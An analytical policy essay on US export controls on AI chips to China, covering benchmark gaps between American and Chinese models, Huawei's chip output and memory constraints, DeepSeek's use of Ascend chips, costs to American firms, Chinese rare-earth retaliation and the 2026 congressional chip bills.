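Percentages can make a gap look small when both models do well. If one model scores 97 percent on a test and another scores 94, the gap is 3 points, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Harder tests show larger differences. Artificial Analysis now gives 60 percent of the weight in its index to questions that aren't public, so developers can't train on them, and 55 percent to complex, multi-step tasks.

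The gap on that index was only 4 points in January, but the two figures aren't fairly comparable because part of the change since then comes from the new tests. 虎嗅网 also reports that the gap recently widened from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. That increase came from a burst of American releases, and a few Chinese releases could narrow the gap again.

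Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage on that index. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for $1.01.

The gap looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the two best American models succeeded six and seven times on the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts.

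Supporters of controls argue that the policy can be useful even if the gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. In the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim argues that the American advantage lies in total computing capacity rather than in the best single model. A country with ten times as many chips can serve more customers, run more AI agents and try more research ideas, even if the two countries' best models are equally good. Heim also predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, which didn't happen by Epoch's measure. His argument for controls is reasonable, but it makes the policy harder to test, because supporters can count both a large gap and a small one as consistent with success.

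### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

The claim that controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking has some obvious support. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's output will grow more slowly in units, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, but its new chips are so much faster that the comparison looks very different in computing power:

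880,000 H100 equivalents (Huawei) ÷ 23 million (Nvidia) ≈ 3.8 percent

Huawei's share would reach only 6 percent under Epoch's most favorable estimate. CFR thinks even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch's figures don't support that, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year. CFR's broader point still holds, because nobody expects Huawei to grow nearly that fast.

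Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch breaks down its 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Huawei chip | Number | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stock from 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

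Half of Huawei's AI chips use slower memory because the company couldn't get enough fast memory. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The controls have opposing effects, though people who call them a success or a failure often treat them as one policy. Limits on finished chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory keep Huawei from serving them all. So far the second effect seems stronger. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and Epoch expects that difference to last until 2030.

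This weakens Huang's argument, at least for now. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so an H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's supply. Each H200 might instead replace a Huawei chip, and take revenue from Huawei, if Huawei had spare capacity. If nearly all of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

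The argument may get stronger as memory becomes easier for Huawei to get, because its sales will then depend more on whether customers want its chips. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Money is already going into that expansion. Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that shares in CXMT, China's leading memory maker, rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading, and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

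### DeepSeek's move to Ascend chips

DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Liang told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 of them. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could run the model for DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, in which the model attempts tasks and other software scores its answers. The numbers don't show that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the initial training, which takes the most computation at once.

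In The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, two people familiar with remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that training on domestic chips was a major priority for the company and that he expected suitable Huawei chips to arrive as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data center with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

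By Liang's estimate, 160,000 Huawei chips would be too few for DeepSeek to train a model as big as the largest American ones, which would take 200,000. That estimate is based on four Huawei chips matching one GB300. Cunningham thinks this ratio is about right for answering questions but should be eight or ten to one for training. At those ratios, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 chips.

Chinese companies can still train good models at home. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each piece of text, and it learned from about 35 trillion pieces:

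6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat is a competent model, though well below the best. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to complete the final run for a model on the scale of Kimi K3, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. A company can wait 49 days for one run, but that run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that a new model requires. Most of the rest goes on experiments, and slow chips reduce the number of ideas a company can test.

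Liang said that the protection Nvidia gets from CUDA, its programming platform, was quickly breaking down because AI can now write the code that makes other chips usable. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* is more cautious, arguing that software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Both can be true, but if AI keeps getting better at moving software between chips, customers who buy American hardware today will be easier to lose, which should worry people who want to sell widely.

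### What would have happened without controls

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Epoch's seven-month average doesn't help much, because its series starts in 2023, after the first controls. There is also no comparison country with similar engineers, companies and industrial policy but unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

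The controls also changed too often to give a clean test. Until late 2023 Chinese companies could buy the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100, and for most of the time after that they could buy the H20. They also smuggled in chips and rented others abroad. If the gap stayed the same through those years, chips may not matter much, or the controls may not yet have made them scarce enough.

China was already pursuing domestic chips when BIS limited AI chip exports in 2022. It had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei had launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China wants control of every layer of its technology and, given recent history, will never want to depend on foreign suppliers. If so, most of the push for domestic chips would have come without the controls. But that history includes American restrictions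 on Huawei, so the controls are partly responsible. Their largest effect was probably on the behavior of private companies like Alibaba, which had preferred Nvidia and had little reason to spend money making worse chips work.

Without export controls, Chinese developers would have had more and better chips, but probably still fewer than American developers, because Chinese companies spend less on computing. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in one year.

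Based on this evidence, I think chip scarcity has slowed Chinese developers, though I can't confidently estimate by how much. The effect is clearest in the size of the models they can train and the number of experiments they can run.

### What the controls cost American companies

Geopolitechs reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next in 2025, and that the company sold no H20s in China in the later quarter. Its revenue from data center chips still rose 50 percent from a year earlier, to $33.8 billion.

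Lost sales in China may cost Nvidia less than they appear to if it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. Supporters of tight limits think chips are scarce, so a chip that China can't buy goes to an American customer. Nvidia has said that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. If so, a sale to an American customer would not replace a lost sale in China.

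*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers a wider group of American suppliers, all with Chinese customers that came under new export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than expected from market movements, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Most did not make up for the lost business with new customers elsewhere. The study compares affected companies with others at the same time, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey. But share prices reflect what investors feared, and most of the cases predate the AI boom.

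A common argument against the controls is that sales in China fund research on the next generation of American chips. ITIF modeled a complete end to American chip sales to China in 2025 and estimated that companies would lose about $77 billion in revenue in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. The estimate assumes that companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research, and the modeled ban is far broader than the present one. Under the controls, Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $12.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 because demand elsewhere grew so fast.

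Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed, since China has been one of their largest markets and is harder to replace. Applied Materials told investors in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue over the following fiscal year. The United States suspended the rule a few weeks later.

No comparable study estimates the value of the controls' security benefits. Delaying a Chinese military capability by a year could be worth far more than $130 billion, or very little if the capability needs few chips. The tight and narrow positions differ most on this point. A military that only wants to run a good published model needs just one server with eight H200s, and Horinger alone has the computing power of about 10,000 such servers. Controls on quantity can't stop that kind of use. They make sense only if the overall size of a country's AI industry is what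 matters, as Sullivan and CFR argue. The narrow approach is difficult too, because officials can't easily check what a buyer does with a chip after it arrives.

### Rare earths and the bargaining over controls

China has retaliated against the United States with export controls of its own. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and some car factories soon ran short of magnets. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

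In its rules of October 9, 2025, China went further and borrowed from American law. A product made outside China would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. BIS's de minimis rule works the same way for American content, but its threshold is usually 25 percent. Washington had for years claimed authority over foreign companies' exports because they contained American content, so it could not easily object to the principle.

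The threat led the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule that November. The latest round of bargaining only extended both sides' suspensions by two months and did not resolve the underlying disagreement.

People who favor tight limits have to acknowledge that each new control invites retaliation, and that China has shown it can hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. They can reply that giving way would encourage Beijing to use the same threat again. Both sides of the dispute have reason to want more mines and refineries outside China, but those take years to build.

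China has also turned away goods that Washington was willing to let companies sell, as when it held back H200 chips in 2026. Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers addicted to American chips can work only if the Chinese government lets the chips in.

### Allies and the June cutoff

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it made no exception for allies. Allied governments had already begun funding their own AI. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in 2024. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and that August South Korea chose five teams to build national models. The restriction gave supporters of these plans a concrete example of the risk of relying on American AI.

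An earlier case suggests that foreign customers may replace American technology if they fear losing access to it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but by that autumn the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

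Replacing a leading AI model is harder than replacing a word processor because the best American models are well ahead, and a company that stops using them has to accept a worse product. A cautious buyer would more likely keep using the American model and hold a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, since the US government can't switch off a copy that is already on a Canadian server. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

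Most allied projects also run on American chips. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. If the cutoff leads allies to build more of their own AI, Nvidia may sell more chips while American model developers lose customers. Allies could keep using the chips they already have if policy changed, but they can lose access to a hosted model within hours.

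A ministry that adopts a published American test method can likewise keep using it whatever the Commerce Department does next. The cutoff is a reason to avoid standards that work only with a particular company's online service, which is a serious problem for an export program built on selling complete packages. Congress or BIS could reduce the damage by publishing the conditions for restricting a model and giving customers in allied countries notice.

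### The GAIN AI Act and the bills of December 2026

In October 2025, the Senate added Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. Before exporting advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that American customers had had the chance to buy them first and that it wasn't offering the foreign buyer better terms. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many chips, supported the act. Nvidia said it addressed a problem that didn't exist.

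According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that got the measure removed from the final bill. A few weeks later, BIS applied much of the same idea to the H200 by forbidding exports to China that would delay an American order.

The politics changed in November 2026, after allegations about Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By December 9 the House's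 final version of the defense bill contained three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to help detect diverted chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, which matters most to the Dutch company ASML.

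Congress had not yet passed the bill, though The Business Times expected it to within days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said the president might have no choice but to bargain.

BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell sales to China, so the Overwatch Act would block few current shipments. It would, however, prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in exchange for concessions such as rare earths. The MATCH Act could do more to limit China's computing power, because Huawei's future output depends on chipmaking machines and memory. But the MATCH Act also depends on the cooperation of other governments, and Washington has just cut off their access to an American product without warning.
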